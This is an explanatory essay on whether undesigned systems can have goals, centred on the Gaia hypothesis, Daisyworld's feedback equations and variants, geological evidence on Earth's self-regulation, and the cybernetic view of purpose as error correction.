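# Attributing Goals to Distributed Systems That Nobody Designed

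## The claim that life regulates the Earth for its own benefit

The Gaia hypothesis is the claim that living things and their surroundings form a system that keeps the Earth habitable. The British chemist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis developed it in the early 1970s. Lovelock's neighbour, the novelist William Golding, suggested naming it after the Greek goddess of the Earth. The hypothesis is the best-known case of a more general puzzle, which is that some systems with many parts behave as though they were pursuing a goal, although nobody built the whole for that goal and no part contains a plan for it. Markets and groups of interacting AI agents are other examples. Attributing a goal to such a system means claiming that its behaviour is directed at an outcome, not merely that it produces one, and people disagree about what would justify that claim.

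Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, proposed that life "acquired control of the planetary environment" soon after it began and has kept that control ever since. Homeostasis means holding a variable within a narrow range despite disturbances, as the human body does with its temperature.

### The evidence of 1974

The idea grew out of a search for life on Mars. In the 1960s NASA asked Lovelock for ways to detect life on another planet, and he proposed analysing the planet's atmosphere instead of the landing site. Organisms take raw materials from an atmosphere and release waste into it, so they should push its chemistry away from the equilibrium it would reach without life. The Martian atmosphere turned out to be close to equilibrium, while the Earth's is very far from it.

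Methane and oxygen react with each other in sunlight. Lovelock and Margulis calculated that the amounts now in the air depart from chemical equilibrium by at least 30 orders of magnitude. Methane lasts about seven years in the air, so something must keep replacing it, and they identified bacteria as the source. They also estimated the air of a lifeless Earth by interpolating between Mars and Venus, and got about 300 millibars of carbon dioxide, compared with the actual 0.3, and 0.3 millibars of oxygen, compared with the actual 210.

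The sun brightens as it ages. Lovelock and Margulis used estimates that its output had risen by 30 to 100 per cent since life began. Lovelock put the rise at 25 per cent in *Hands up for the Gaia hypothesis*, a 1990 commentary in *Nature*. Lovelock and Margulis estimated that under the fainter early sun, an atmosphere with nitrogen and carbon dioxide levels much like today's would have left the surface at about −5 °C, and colder once ice began to reflect sunlight. Yet they interpreted the geological record as evidence of liquid water throughout.

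They inferred control from this constancy. They argued that if ammonia, a greenhouse gas that microbes produce, kept the early Earth warm, steady production would not have been enough. A bad spell for the producers, or the evolution of a microbe that consumed ammonia, would have set off irreversible cooling. They concluded that there had to be "a system able to sense the trend" and oppose it.

The chemical evidence of 1974 strongly supports the claim that life remade the atmosphere, but gives much weaker support to the claim that life regulates it. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle 2025) sets out the replies of the critic Toby Tyrrell. He argues that chemical disequilibrium requires only that life affect its environment, and that global glaciations show temperatures did leave the habitable range, so life's survival owed a good deal to luck. *Function,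 chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha 2025) adds that any planet that absorbs sunlight and emits heat should settle into some steady state, whether or not anything lives there, though in their view a Gaian explanation might be needed for why the Earth's steady state has stayed habitable for some 4 billion years.

### "By" and "for"

The title of the 1974 paper also combines two claims. "By the biosphere" means that living things do the regulating. "For the biosphere" can be read weakly, to mean that the regulation is good for life, or strongly, to mean that the regulation exists *because* it is good for life. Only the strong reading attributes a goal.

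Whether living things produce an effect is a separate question from whether the effect exists for their benefit. A botanical garden heats its greenhouse for the plants, but the plants don't produce the heat. Photosynthesising microbes did fill the air with oxygen, and animals now depend on it, but to the microbes it was a waste product, and Lovelock and Margulis themselves thought that its arrival must have destroyed "a vast range of species". Hermida and Okasha give the more familiar example of earthworms, which aerate the soil by burrowing and so increase the diversity of plants. This increase is a by-product, because natural selection did not favour burrowing for that effect.

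Much of the argument over Gaia depends on what a writer means by "for". The biologist Tyler Volk holds that organisms do not build the environment for their own benefit and that Gaia consists of the by-products of their metabolism. He regards this view as a development of the hypothesis, but Hermida and Okasha regard it as a rejection. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), who are proponents of the hypothesis, define it in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* as the claim that the behaviours which emerge from the whole system are "generally beneficial for life". This is the weak reading, and one could accept it and still deny that the biosphere has a goal.

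Kirchner (1989), in *The Gaia hypothesis*, found that published versions of the claim range from the self-evident to the highly speculative. His classification of them is still in use.

| Version | Claim | "By" life? | "For" life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | Life affects air, water and rock | Influence only | No claim |
| Coevolutionary | Life and its surroundings shape each other as both change | Mutual influence, with or without regulation | No claim |
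| Homeostatic | Feedbacks that run through living things stabilise the global environment | Yes | Only so far as stability helps |
| Teleological | Life regulates the environment for its own sake | Yes | Yes, as the reason for the regulation |
| Optimising | Life alters the environment until it suits life best | Yes | Yes, and to the greatest possible degree |

Nobody now disputes the influential version, but evidence for it can be mistaken for evidence for the versions lower in the table. Methane in an oxygen-rich atmosphere, for example, supports the first row but is almost no evidence about the last two. Supporters have also moved between rows. *The Gaia Hypothesis* (Kirchner, 2003) collects restatements from three decades. They include a 1982 paper in which Lovelock and a colleague described the climate as held "at an optimum by and for the biosphere", and a 1995 passage in which Lovelock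 called the hypothesis of the 1970s "wrong" and described self-regulation as emerging as life and the planet evolve together. Kirchner concluded that scientists had generally abandoned "by and for", but the underlying disagreement continues. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) still contrasts the conventional picture of happy accidents with the possibility that selection favours stable cycles.

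### Goals without minds

In this dispute, a *goal* is an outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed. A *function* belongs to a part or trait, and evolutionary biologists define it as the effect for which natural selection favoured that trait. For example, the function of a bird of paradise's courtship dance is to attract mates, though it also attracts predators as a by-product.

*Teleology* explains things by saying that they happen for the sake of what they bring about. Scientists distrust it because a future result cannot cause a present event. But biologists still wanted to be able to say that a turtle comes ashore to lay its eggs, and in 1958 Colin Pittendrigh coined *teleonomy* for behaviour that is directed at an end through ordinary causes, without foresight. Ernst Mayr later illustrated the distinction with the wood thrush. Saying that it migrates "in order to escape"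 the winter implies that an inherited program governs the journey, while saying that it migrates "and thereby escapes" the winter only reports the result. The strong and weak readings of "for" differ in the same way.

*Agency* requires more than a goal. An agent acts on its surroundings and chooses its actions based on their likely effects.

A system can have a goal in this sense without being conscious (having experiences) or intelligent (finding means to its ends well and flexibly). The human body keeps blood sugar steady with insulin, which lowers it, and glucagon, which raises it, whether or not the person has heard of either hormone. Lovelock claimed only this kind of goal for the planet. *A Goddess of the Earth?*, a page of University of Michigan teaching notes, opens with a line from one of his later books in which he describes organisms operating the feedbacks "automatically and unconsciously".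 The fact that bacteria do not think is therefore not an objection to the Gaia hypothesis.

### Whether the hypothesis was teleological

By 1990 critics had often accused Lovelock of teleology. "Neither Lynn Margulis nor I have ever proposed a teleological hypothesis," he wrote in *Nature*. He said they had never described planetary self-regulation as purposeful, or as involving foresight or planning by living things, but he conceded that their early statements had been imprecise.

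He was right about foresight and planning, but the 1974 paper contradicts what he said about purpose. In it, Lovelock and Margulis called the atmosphere "a contrivance specifically constituted for a set of purposes" and asked what each gas was for, as a physiologist might ask about fibrinogen, a protein in blood. They acknowledged that such questions would be circular outside the Gaia hypothesis. Lovelock's *A new look at life on Earth* (1979) described a system that "seeks an optimal physical and chemical environment" for life. Lenton, who defends Gaia, accepts in *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (2025) that the early description was teleological.

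The wording also affected the argument. Lovelock and Margulis noted that methane production takes as much as 5 per cent of the energy that photosynthesis captures. They reasoned that biology doesn't normally waste energy, so the methane must have an important purpose. They suggested that it carries hydrogen up to where it can escape into space, which maintains the level of oxygen below. This reasoning is sensible for a trait of an organism, because natural selection tends to remove traits that use a lot of energy without benefiting their bearers. It works for a biosphere only if something has selected among biospheres in a similar way.

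Two evolutionary critics argued that natural selection could not have given the Earth such a purpose. The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle reviewed Lovelock's book in 1981, and recalled long afterwards that it had "both delighted and infuriated" him. In the review, which Boyle quotes at length, Doolittle credited Lovelock with avoiding teleology by assuming that natural selection had produced Gaia. But he objected that selection could not have done so, since organisms that did nothing to regulate the planet would outbreed the rest long before any of them felt the damage. Richard Dawkins followed in 1982. In a passage reproduced by Meynell and Lopez in *Gaia*, he argued that the comparison with an organism would require "a set of rival Gaias" on different planets, most of them dead by now, and some way for the successful ones to reproduce. A single planet has no such history, so nothing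 could have given it a purpose. Lovelock's denial of foresight does not answer this objection, which never depended on foresight. Doolittle has since softened his position, and in *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025) he looks for forms of selection that could apply to the whole of life.

### A thermostat without a maker

The objection is based on an old rule. Lenton observes that, since the nineteenth century, philosophers have thought it sound to attribute functions only to artefacts, which an engineer made for a purpose, and to organisms, where natural selection takes the engineer's place. The rule excludes the biosphere because it is neither an artefact nor an organism.

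A household thermostat clicks, uses a little electricity and holds the room at 20 °C. Only the last of these is its goal, because that is what its engineers built it to do. Their intention also explains why a broken thermostat in a freezing room is failing, since it still has the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C.

No one can look up the values that the biosphere supposedly maintains. Lovelock and Margulis suggested three things it might control: chemical composition, acidity, and surface temperature between 45° north and 45° south. Failures are just as hard to identify. Critics take the global glaciations as proof that nothing regulates the temperature, while advocates, Boyle reports, take them as signs of an imperfect regulator that has improved with time. In 1990 Lovelock proposed a different target, suggesting that life might be most vigorous during ice ages, which would make the present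 mild climate "a planetary fever". The same temperature record can therefore be interpreted as success, failure or illness. Kirchner warned that a search for examples that confirm Gaia "will always succeed" if those who search may reinterpret the theory or the observations as they go.

If a goal is to be more than a way of talking, something must do the job that the maker's intention does for the thermostat. There are four main proposals, each of which yields a test:

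- A system has a goal if, when something pushes it away from an outcome, it responds in ways that bring it back.
- A system has a goal if its behaviour exists because the same behaviour produced that outcome in the past, and survived or spread as a result.
- A system has a goal if treating it as a pursuer of that outcome predicts what it will do better than the available alternatives.
- A system has a goal if it would act differently, and still towards the same outcome, were its actions to have different effects.

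Different tests for whether a system has a goal can give different results. Daisyworld, an imaginary planet whose dark and light daisies keep its temperature steady, passes a test based on correcting disturbances but fails one that requires a history of selection among planets.

Wrongly attributing a purpose and wrongly denying one can both do harm. People who imagine a purpose may rely on protection that does not exist. Kirchner found that the Earth does not tightly regulate carbon dioxide on human timescales, so anyone who expected the biosphere to absorb industrial emissions for its own good would have been wrong. An imagined purpose can also end an inquiry too early, because "the atmosphere needs methane" sounds like an explanation of why there is methane. Gaian thinking did, however, lead researchers to discover that the oceans emit dimethyl sulphide, a gas that helps clouds form, on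 a global scale. They first thought the gas helped keep the planet's temperature stable, but Kirchner noted that later evidence suggested it cools the planet when the planet is already cold.

People who miss a directed process make the opposite mistake. They treat a system as passive when it will counteract what they do. In 1979 Lovelock raised the possibility that pollution might provoke a compensating change, perhaps in the climate, that suited the biosphere as a whole but harmed human beings. In 1990 he described a slower version, in which extra cloud might at first hide the warming from greenhouse gases. People would conclude that scientists had exaggerated the danger and would keep emitting until the clouds could no longer offset the warming.

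## How far Daisyworld and the real Earth regulate themselves

Under all four tests, the biosphere can have a goal only if it regulates something. In the early 1980s critics doubted that living things could regulate a planet without planning ahead or making sacrifices for one another. Lovelock answered them with Daisyworld, a model whose equations Watson and Lovelock (1983) set out in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*. They wanted to show that ordinary growth could hold a planet's temperature steady. They wrote that they were "not trying to model the Earth", so Daisyworld can show only what is possible. Evidence of whether the Earth has regulated itself has to come from the geological record.

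### The equations

Daisyworld has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, so its temperature depends only on the brightness of its sun and how much sunlight its surface reflects. Black daisies reflect less light than bare soil, and white daisies reflect more. Water and nutrients are plentiful, so temperature alone determines how fast the daisies grow.

Let $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ be the fractions of the planet that black and white daisies cover. They change over time $t$ at the rates

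$$\frac{d\alpha_b}{dt} = \alpha_b\,(x\beta_b - \gamma), \qquad \frac{d\alpha_w}{dt} = \alpha_w\,(x\beta_w - \gamma)$$

Here $\beta_b$ and $\beta_w$ are the growth rates of the two species, $\gamma$ is their death rate, and $x = p - \alpha_b - \alpha_w$ is the fertile ground that is still bare, where $p$ is the fertile share of the planet. Watson and Lovelock set $\gamma$ to 0.3 and $p$ to 1. A species spreads when $x\beta$ is greater than $\gamma$ and shrinks when $x\beta$ is less than $\gamma$. Because $x$ falls as the ground fills up, neither species can spread forever.

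Growth depends on the local temperature $T_i$ in °C, where $i$ stands for $b$ or $w$:

$$\beta_i = 1 - 0.003265\,(22.5 - T_i)^2$$

This curve, which is the same for both species, is a parabola that peaks at a growth rate of 1 at 22.5 °C and falls to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C. Nothing grows outside those limits.

The albedo of a surface is the fraction of sunlight that it reflects. Watson and Lovelock gave black daisies an albedo $A_b$ of 0.25, bare ground an albedo $A_g$ of 0.5 and white daisies an albedo $A_w$ of 0.75. The albedo of the whole planet, $A$, is the average of these, weighted by area:

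$$A = \alpha_g A_g + \alpha_b A_b + \alpha_w A_w, \qquad \alpha_g = 1 - \alpha_b - \alpha_w$$

The planet radiates as much energy as it absorbs, which fixes its mean temperature $T_e$:

$$\sigma\,(T_e + 273)^4 = SL\,(1 - A)$$

The Stefan–Boltzmann constant $\sigma$ relates a body's temperature to the energy it radiates. $S$ is a fixed flow of energy, 917 watts per square metre, and $L$ is the sun's brightness relative to that standard. When $L$ is 1, a lifeless Daisyworld is at about 27 °C.

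The last equation gives the temperature of each patch of daisies:

$$(T_i + 273)^4 = q\,(A - A_i) + (T_e + 273)^4$$

The constant $q$ expresses how poorly heat spreads between patches. If $q$ is zero, heat spreads perfectly and every patch has the same temperature. If $q$ equals $SL/\sigma$, no heat moves at all and each patch depends only on the sunlight it absorbs. Watson and Lovelock kept $q$ below a fifth of that upper limit. In the range of temperatures where daisies live, a simpler rule is normally accurate to within 2 °C:

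$$T_i = T_e + q'(A - A_i), \qquad q' = 20\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

A patch darker than the planet's average is therefore warmer than average, and a paler patch is cooler.

### Why the daisies' temperatures stay fixed

If both species survive and their areas have stopped changing, both brackets in the growth equations must equal zero, so $x\beta_b = \gamma = x\beta_w$. The two species compete for the same bare ground $x$ and die at the same rate $\gamma$, so their growth rates $\beta_b$ and $\beta_w$ must be equal.

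Black daisies are always warmer than white ones. Two different temperatures give the same growth rate on a symmetrical curve only if they lie equally far from its peak, on opposite sides:

$$T_b - 22.5 = 22.5 - T_w$$

The local temperature rule gives the gap between them:

$$T_b - T_w = q'(A_w - A_b) = 20 \times 0.5 = 10\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

The black daisies therefore settle at 27.5 °C and the white daisies at 17.5 °C. The sun's brightness, $L$, does not appear in either result, so as long as both species survive, their temperatures return to these values however bright the sun is. *Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008), a review of 25 years of work on the model, gives the other constants that follow. Both species grow at a rate of 0.918, and together they always cover 67.3 per cent of the planet, with only the mix of black and white changing as the sun's brightness changes.

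If the sun brightens a little, every patch warms. The black daisies were already too hot, so they grow more slowly, while the white daisies were too cool and now grow faster. White daisies spread over ground that black daisies lose, the planet reflects more light, and the patches cool until both species are back at their old temperatures. Nothing on the planet measures a temperature and compares it with a target. The equations include 22.5 °C, but only as the temperature at which daisies grow fastest.

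The planet's mean temperature does not stay fixed. Bare ground has an albedo halfway between those of the two daisies, so it stays at 22.5 °C. The mean is an average of three constant temperatures, 27.5, 22.5 and 17.5 °C, weighted by area. As the sun brightens, white daisies replace black ones and the average *falls*. Both species survive from about $L = 0.75$ to $L = 1.38$, and over that range the mean drops from about 26 °C to about 19 °C, while a lifeless planet would warm from about 6 °C to 52 °C. Watson and Lovelock proved the general result by holding the local temperatures constant and differentiating the exact equations:

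$$\frac{dT_e}{dL} = -\frac{q\sigma\,(T_e + 273)}{4SL^2\,(1 - q\sigma/SL)}$$

This is negative whenever $q$ is less than $SL/\sigma$, that is, whenever some heat flows from warm patches to cool ones. Daisyworld holds the temperatures of the two kinds of daisy constant, so someone who watched only the planet's mean temperature would see an overcorrection and might conclude that Daisyworld was a poor thermostat.

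### Where regulation collapses

In *Daisyworld revisited*, Lenton and Lovelock (2001) ran the model with a sun that slowly brightened and then dimmed. Black daisies appeared at $L = 0.68$ and the last white daisies died at about $L = 1.5$. These thresholds are slightly lower than the original model's because the standard sun was about 4 per cent brighter. The increase in sunlight between them would have warmed a lifeless planet by 60 °C, but the daisies kept the temperature within an 11 °C range.

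Once the black daisies are gone, the temperature again rises as the sun brightens. Above about $L = 1.44$ the white daisies are past their optimum, and the feedback changes sign. Extra heat slows their growth, so they cover less ground, and the planet reflects less light and warms further. At $L = 1.5$ the warming runs away and all the daisies die.

Dimming the sun slightly does not bring the daisies back. The bare planet is much hotter than it was when white daisies cooled it, and seeds cannot grow until $L$ has fallen to about 1.16. At any $L$ between 1.16 and 1.5, the planet can therefore be either mild and full of daisies or hot and dead, depending on its history. The living planet also becomes fragile before it collapses. Through most of the range, its temperature recovers from the loss of half the daisies in about two generations. Near the end, recovery takes 11 generations, and from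 about $L = 1.35$ the same loss kills everything.

### The charge that regulation is "baked in"

Daisyworld persuaded few evolutionary biologists. Arthur and Wilkinson quote a 2024 book in which Doolittle dismisses its regulation as "baked in". Boyle explains the objection by comparing the daisies with insulin and glucagon, two hormones that natural selection matched to the task of steadying blood sugar. On Daisyworld the modellers did the matching, since the species that benefits from a warm spell is also the one that cools the planet. If white daisies had preferred colder conditions than black ones, they could have cooled the planet, grown faster as a result, and cooled it further.

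Wood and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the model, concede much of this. A black daisy warms both itself and the planet, so a trait that helps its owner in the cold also helps everything else. They call this a special case that is not very common in nature. Lenton and Lovelock agree that it is special, and their own main example from the Earth works differently. Organisms that break down rock probably evolved to do so because it gives them phosphorus, and the resulting effect on the climate is a by-product.

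The objection is correct about the 1983 model, whose creators chose every relevant trait. Later modellers let some of those traits vary or evolve, which is a fairer test of whether regulation depends on convenient choices.

The daisies' colour was the easiest feature to let vary. Dawkins had predicted that daisies which saved resources by not making pigment would ruin the system, because they would enjoy a climate that others maintained. Lovelock added grey daisies with a 5 per cent growth advantage, and they prospered only while the temperature was comfortable. When it became too hot, white daisies took over again, because pale pigment helped them more than faster growth helped the grey ones. Making pigment was never a sacrifice for the white daisies, since it cooled them before it cooled the planet.

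Lenton and Lovelock then started with a single daisy that was the colour of the soil and so had no effect on temperature, and let its albedo mutate at random in steps of 0.05. A darker type spread while the planet was cool. As the sun brightened, paler types replaced it one after another and kept the planet's temperature a little above the optimum. The table gives the range of sunlight over which daisies survived in several of their runs.

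| Version of the model | Daisies appear at $L$ | Daisies die out at $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Daisies the colour of the soil, with no effect on temperature | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| Original black and white daisies | 0.68 | 1.50 |
| Grey "cheats" added | 0.68 | 1.50 |
| Colour evolves, with a maximum albedo of 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| Colour evolves, with a maximum albedo of 1 | 0.74 | 3.20 |
| Preferred temperature evolves within limits | 0.51 | 2.32 |

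Selection can produce the regulator, but only if the right mutations appear in time. The runs with evolving colour used a high mutation rate. At a tenth of that rate, only one run in ten produced all the paler types and lasted to $L = 1.5$. In two runs, no new type ever became common and life ended at about $L = 1.1$.

Regulation is harder to preserve when the daisies' preferred temperature can evolve. Black daisies live at 27.5 °C, so one would expect them to evolve to prefer that temperature. When Robertson and Robinson built this into a model in 1998, regulation disappeared because black daisies adapted to the heat instead of giving way to white ones. Lenton and Lovelock replied that the model allowed life to flourish near absolute zero. When they limited how far daisies could adapt, regulation returned. Wood and colleagues add that organisms able to adapt to anything would not need a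 regulated planet.

This reply works, but Boyle points out that if limits on adaptation always stopped organisms from pushing the environment too far, life could never drive itself extinct. Those limits would then be enough to explain why life persists, and no Gaian explanation would be needed.

### Models in which life wrecks the climate

In some versions of Daisyworld, feedback through living things does harm. Ralph Keeling added a plant that he called kudzu, as dark as the black daisies but with an optimum of 33 °C. It outcompeted them on warm, dark patches and wiped them out, then heated the planet until the white daisies died. A single species could regulate the temperature only weakly, so the kudzu died too, leaving no life on the planet.

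Kudzu was put there on purpose, but similar plants can evolve. Wood and some of his co-authors had published a model in 2006 in which colour and preferred temperature both evolved on a two-dimensional grid. Dark daisies that grew best in heat kept emerging. They made conditions worse for every daisy, including themselves, but spread because they harmed their neighbours more. The population crashed, patches that happened to contain none of these daisies recovered and spread, and the cycle began again. Temperature swung over hundreds of generations, but life survived.

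Some of the conditions for regulation are easy to overlook. Daisies on a grid do not regulate the planet's temperature if empty sites regrow black or white according to each colour's share of the whole population. Wood and colleagues report that nobody had published this version, mainly because it failed. Regulation returns if seeds fall only on neighbouring sites. In another grid model, regulation worked well despite scattered patches of infertile ground until about 41 per cent of the planet was infertile. The vegetation then broke up into islands, and regulation began to fail.

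The number of successful Daisyworlds is weak evidence that regulation is common, because failed models may go unpublished. Models with randomly chosen traits are more informative. Dyke and Weaver (2013), in *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems*, simulated 100 kinds of organism and one environmental variable, such as temperature, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each kind had a random preferred value and pushed the variable up or down with a random strength. Dyke and Weaver then applied a steadily growing outside force that, on its own, would have made the variable climb faster and faster. With the organisms present, the variable stayed close to one value for a long time, jumped, and settled near another.

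To see why, let $E$ be the variable, $P$ the outside force and $F(E)$ the organisms' combined push. $E$ changes at a rate proportional to $P + F(E)$, so it can rest only where $F(E) = -P$. A resting point is stable if $F$ slopes downwards there, because a small rise in $E$ then produces a push back down. When the organisms' traits are random, $F$ is an irregular curve with many downward slopes. As $P$ grows, the resting point slides a short way down one slope, and when it reaches the bottom, $E$ jumps to another slope.

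This model is the best answer to the objection that regulation has to be built in, because nobody matched its organisms to the task. (Watson and Lovelock had partly answered the objection in 1983, when they reversed one of their feedbacks and still found regulation.) But the values that the system holds steady are set by chance. They suit whichever organisms happen to be common at those values, and after a shock the system may settle on quite different ones. Dyke and Weaver also found that adding environmental variables, of which the Earth has many, greatly increased the number of stable states but lowered the chance that a system would settle within habitable bounds.

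All this evidence comes from computers. *A synthetic microbial Daisyworld* (Maull, Pla Mauri and colleagues, 2024) noted that Daisyworld still existed only as mathematics and code, and proposed building one out of microbes.

### A thermostat that works without life

When Lovelock and Margulis estimated that the early Earth should have frozen, they assumed roughly today's level of carbon dioxide. There is a good reason, unrelated to life, to think that the level was higher.

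Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which dissolves in rainwater to form a weak acid. The acid weathers silicate rock, the main material of the Earth's crust, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where the carbon ends up in limestone. Shell-building organisms make most limestone today, but it can form without them. When the planet warms, the weathering reactions speed up and more rain falls, so carbon dioxide is removed faster. This weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the planet. When the planet cools, weathering slows and volcanic carbon dioxide builds up. Walker, Hays and Kasting described this feedback in 1981. It takes hundreds of thousands of years to act, and it would have kept more carbon dioxide in the air when the sun was fainter.

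The silicate weathering feedback greatly weakens the 1974 argument for control, since a planet can stay within a habitable range for billions of years without organisms. Organisms may still have played a part, because roots and microbes break rock down much faster than rain does alone. Lenton and Lovelock cite estimates that this has cut carbon dioxide between 10-fold and 1,000-fold and cooled the planet by 15 to 45 °C. They add another 10 to 15 °C of cooling for the clouds that form with the help of dimethyl sulphide from marine algae. They suggest that the mean temperature might be 40 to 75 °C without these organisms, and that most organisms with complex cells could not live above 50 °C. They warn that the two effects may not simply add up, partly because weathering without life would offset some of the warming.

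These figures are very uncertain, and even if they are right, they measure how much organisms influence the climate, not whether they regulate it. A radiator that is always on warms a room without regulating its temperature. To regulate the climate, organisms would have to cool the planet more when it was warm and less when it was cold.

Watson and Lovelock sketched how that might happen. If the planet cools, barren polar regions expand and biological activity falls, so organisms remove less carbon dioxide and the planet warms. Lenton and Lovelock think that the evolution of land plants brought the Earth into this regime, because carbon dioxide and temperature fell until they began to limit the plants' growth. The loop is plausible, but nobody had properly measured its strength when Lenton and Lovelock wrote, and much of it consists of plants accelerating a feedback that existed before them.

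### Oxygen and ice

The largest change that life has made to the planet was not regulation. Microbes began to release oxygen through photosynthesis about 3 billion years ago. About 2.4 billion years ago the gas accumulated in the air, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation, and the atmosphere never returned to its earlier state. Boyle describes how chemical cycles that could run in an oxygen-rich world displaced those that depended on the absence of oxygen. The organisms that came to dominate were suited to the new conditions, as the survivors of any upheaval would be.

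Lenton treats the Great Oxidation as one of several reorganisations on the way to a more productive and more stable biosphere. He reports little sign that it set off a burst of new kinds of metabolism, because most already existed. The event was a failure of homeostasis on any definition, since oxygen rose a very long way and stayed there. The strongest evidence that oxygen is regulated comes from the feedbacks that have since limited its rise and fall.

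The snowball episodes, when ice covered most or all of the planet, are failures too. They happened near the beginning and end of the Proterozoic, the aeon from about 2.5 billion to 540 million years ago. The last series ran from about 720 to 635 million years ago. Lenton says it is unclear whether the biosphere or something outside it triggered them.

The planet recovered from the ice each time, and these recoveries are some of the best evidence that the Earth has a thermostat. Supporters of Gaia could cite them, but they are evidence for the lifeless thermostat, since the usual explanation is silicate weathering. With the rocks under ice and little rain, weathering almost stopped, and volcanic carbon dioxide built up until the ice melted.

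### Tyrrell's case and Lenton's

Toby Tyrrell used the glaciations as part of a detailed case against Gaia in a 2013 book. Boyle lists Tyrrell's other arguments, which differ a good deal in strength.

Tyrrell argues that a slightly warmer Earth with more carbon dioxide would probably support more plant growth, so nothing is holding temperature or carbon dioxide at the best value for life. This refutes the optimising version of the Gaia hypothesis but not the weaker ones, since a thermostat can hold a room steady at an uncomfortable temperature. He also argues that temperature determines how much life there is and how fast it lives, but that life has little influence on temperature. That is hard to reconcile with the estimates of how much organisms have cooled the planet, though less so if the true figure is near the bottom of the range.

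His more damaging argument is that evolutionary innovations in how organisms live have been at least as likely to harm life's prospects as to improve them. Boyle, who is trying to rescue the hypothesis, admits that there is no clear reason why the by-products of organisms should favour habitability more than the products of lifeless chemistry do.

The two sides sometimes agree on a mechanism and disagree about what it proves. Seawater contains nitrogen and phosphorus in nearly the same ratio as plankton do. Some microbes can take nitrogen from the air, so they can grow when the water runs short of it, and in time they replenish the supply. They lose their advantage when nitrogen is plentiful. This negative feedback runs entirely through living things. Tyrrell replies that it results from competition between organisms with different needs and is nothing like the homeostasis of a body. He may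 be right, but competition still regulates the nitrogen supply, just as it regulates temperature in Daisyworld.

In 2025 Lenton argued from long-term trends that there is a net tendency towards better conditions for life, though he accepts that life has sometimes destabilised the planet. New kinds of metabolism appeared quickly until about 3 billion years ago and more slowly afterwards. The total growth of the biosphere approached its present order of magnitude by about 2.7 billion years ago, and land plants later roughly doubled it. Since the last Snowball Earth episodes, swings in the carbon isotopes preserved in limestone, which record disturbances of the carbon cycle, have become smaller. Background extinction rates have fallen and diversity has risen.

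He compares this record with a null model in which biospheres have no built-in tendency to become more stable. Under that model, upheavals that start within the biosphere should be as frequent and as large late in its history as early on. Researchers have linked the first two of the five great mass extinctions of the past 540 million years to the spread of land plants, and they attribute the last three to volcanoes or an asteroid. This is consistent with a decline in disasters that start within the biosphere, but five events are too few to establish a trend.

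The trends in growth and metabolism show how much life there is, and a biosphere can grow without regulating anything. There is less evidence about stability, and Lenton himself says it is hard to tell whether stability has increased. No sedimentary rocks survive from before about 3.8 billion years ago, outside disturbances have changed in frequency, and researchers often cannot tell whether an upheaval began inside or outside the biosphere. The best data on extinctions cover only the last 13 per cent or so of life's history, and mostly concern organisms large enough to leave obvious fossils. In addition, observers could exist only on a planet that had stayed habitable, so a long run of good conditions is less surprising than it looks.

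### What a testable hypothesis must claim

Because so many events can be read both ways, Boyle asks how anyone should calculate the overall tally. He answers that the hypothesis should be easier to prove wrong, and that it must therefore propose a planetary-scale system that promotes habitability and depends on life. If the system didn't have to depend on life, the hypothesis would amount to the observation that planets have feedbacks. It also has to include the promotion of habitability to add anything to the accepted idea that life and its surroundings change each other.

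These conditions exclude much of the usual evidence. Silicate weathering is planetary and promotes habitability but does not depend on life. The Great Oxidation was planetary and depended on life, but whether it promoted habitability depends on the organism. The nitrogen feedback fits the conditions better, if a stable supply of nutrients in the oceans counts as promoting habitability for life as a whole.

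Boyle also predicts that any lasting life elsewhere will occur together with a planet-wide chemical disequilibrium. A long-inhabited planet with an atmosphere near equilibrium would refute this, but one with the predicted disequilibrium would do much less to confirm it. As Tyrrell objected about the Earth's atmosphere, disequilibrium shows only that life affects an atmosphere.

A prediction by Lenton distinguishes the possibilities better. Stars like the sun brighten with age, so the zone in which lifeless weathering can keep a planet's water liquid moves slowly outwards. If biospheres prolong their own survival, some old ones should still exist near that zone's inner edge, or even closer to the star, where a lifeless planet would have become too hot. They would resemble Daisyworld at $L = 1.4$, which stays habitable only because it has life. If biospheres have no such tendency, most should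 die young, and the survivors should be spread evenly across the zone. The test requires a sample of inhabited planets and a reliable theory of where lifeless ones stay habitable, and astronomers do not yet have the sample.

On present evidence, life has helped regulate the Earth, but only modestly. The Earth has had liquid water for most of its history, with at least two global glaciations, and weathering would have provided much of that stability even on a lifeless planet. Organisms have shifted the temperature, perhaps by tens of degrees, and may have made weathering respond more strongly to temperature changes, though nobody knows by how much. The case for biological regulation is stronger for oxygen, once it had accumulated, and for nutrients in the sea, because the stabilising feedbacks there run through living things. Nothing in the record supports the 1974 claim that life took control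 of the planet soon after it arose and has kept control ever since.

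## Feedback as a test of having a goal

A thermostat, a human body and a homing torpedo all correct their own departures from some outcome. On one account of purpose, having a goal is just this kind of self-correction, so the Earth would have a goal if it regulated itself even modestly. The account is attractive because anyone can test a system for a goal by experiment, without knowing who built it, how it evolved or whether it has a mind. Its main difficulty is that a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom when pushed, so the marble would seem to have a goal too.

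### Purpose as the correction of error

The account comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on a way to aim guns at moving targets. The project failed but, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led him to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, then set out to classify behaviour using only an object's inputs and outputs.

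"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, and relies on examples. People build a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands are not moving toward any final position. A gun can be aimed at a target, but it can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own, because seeking the target is part of how it works.

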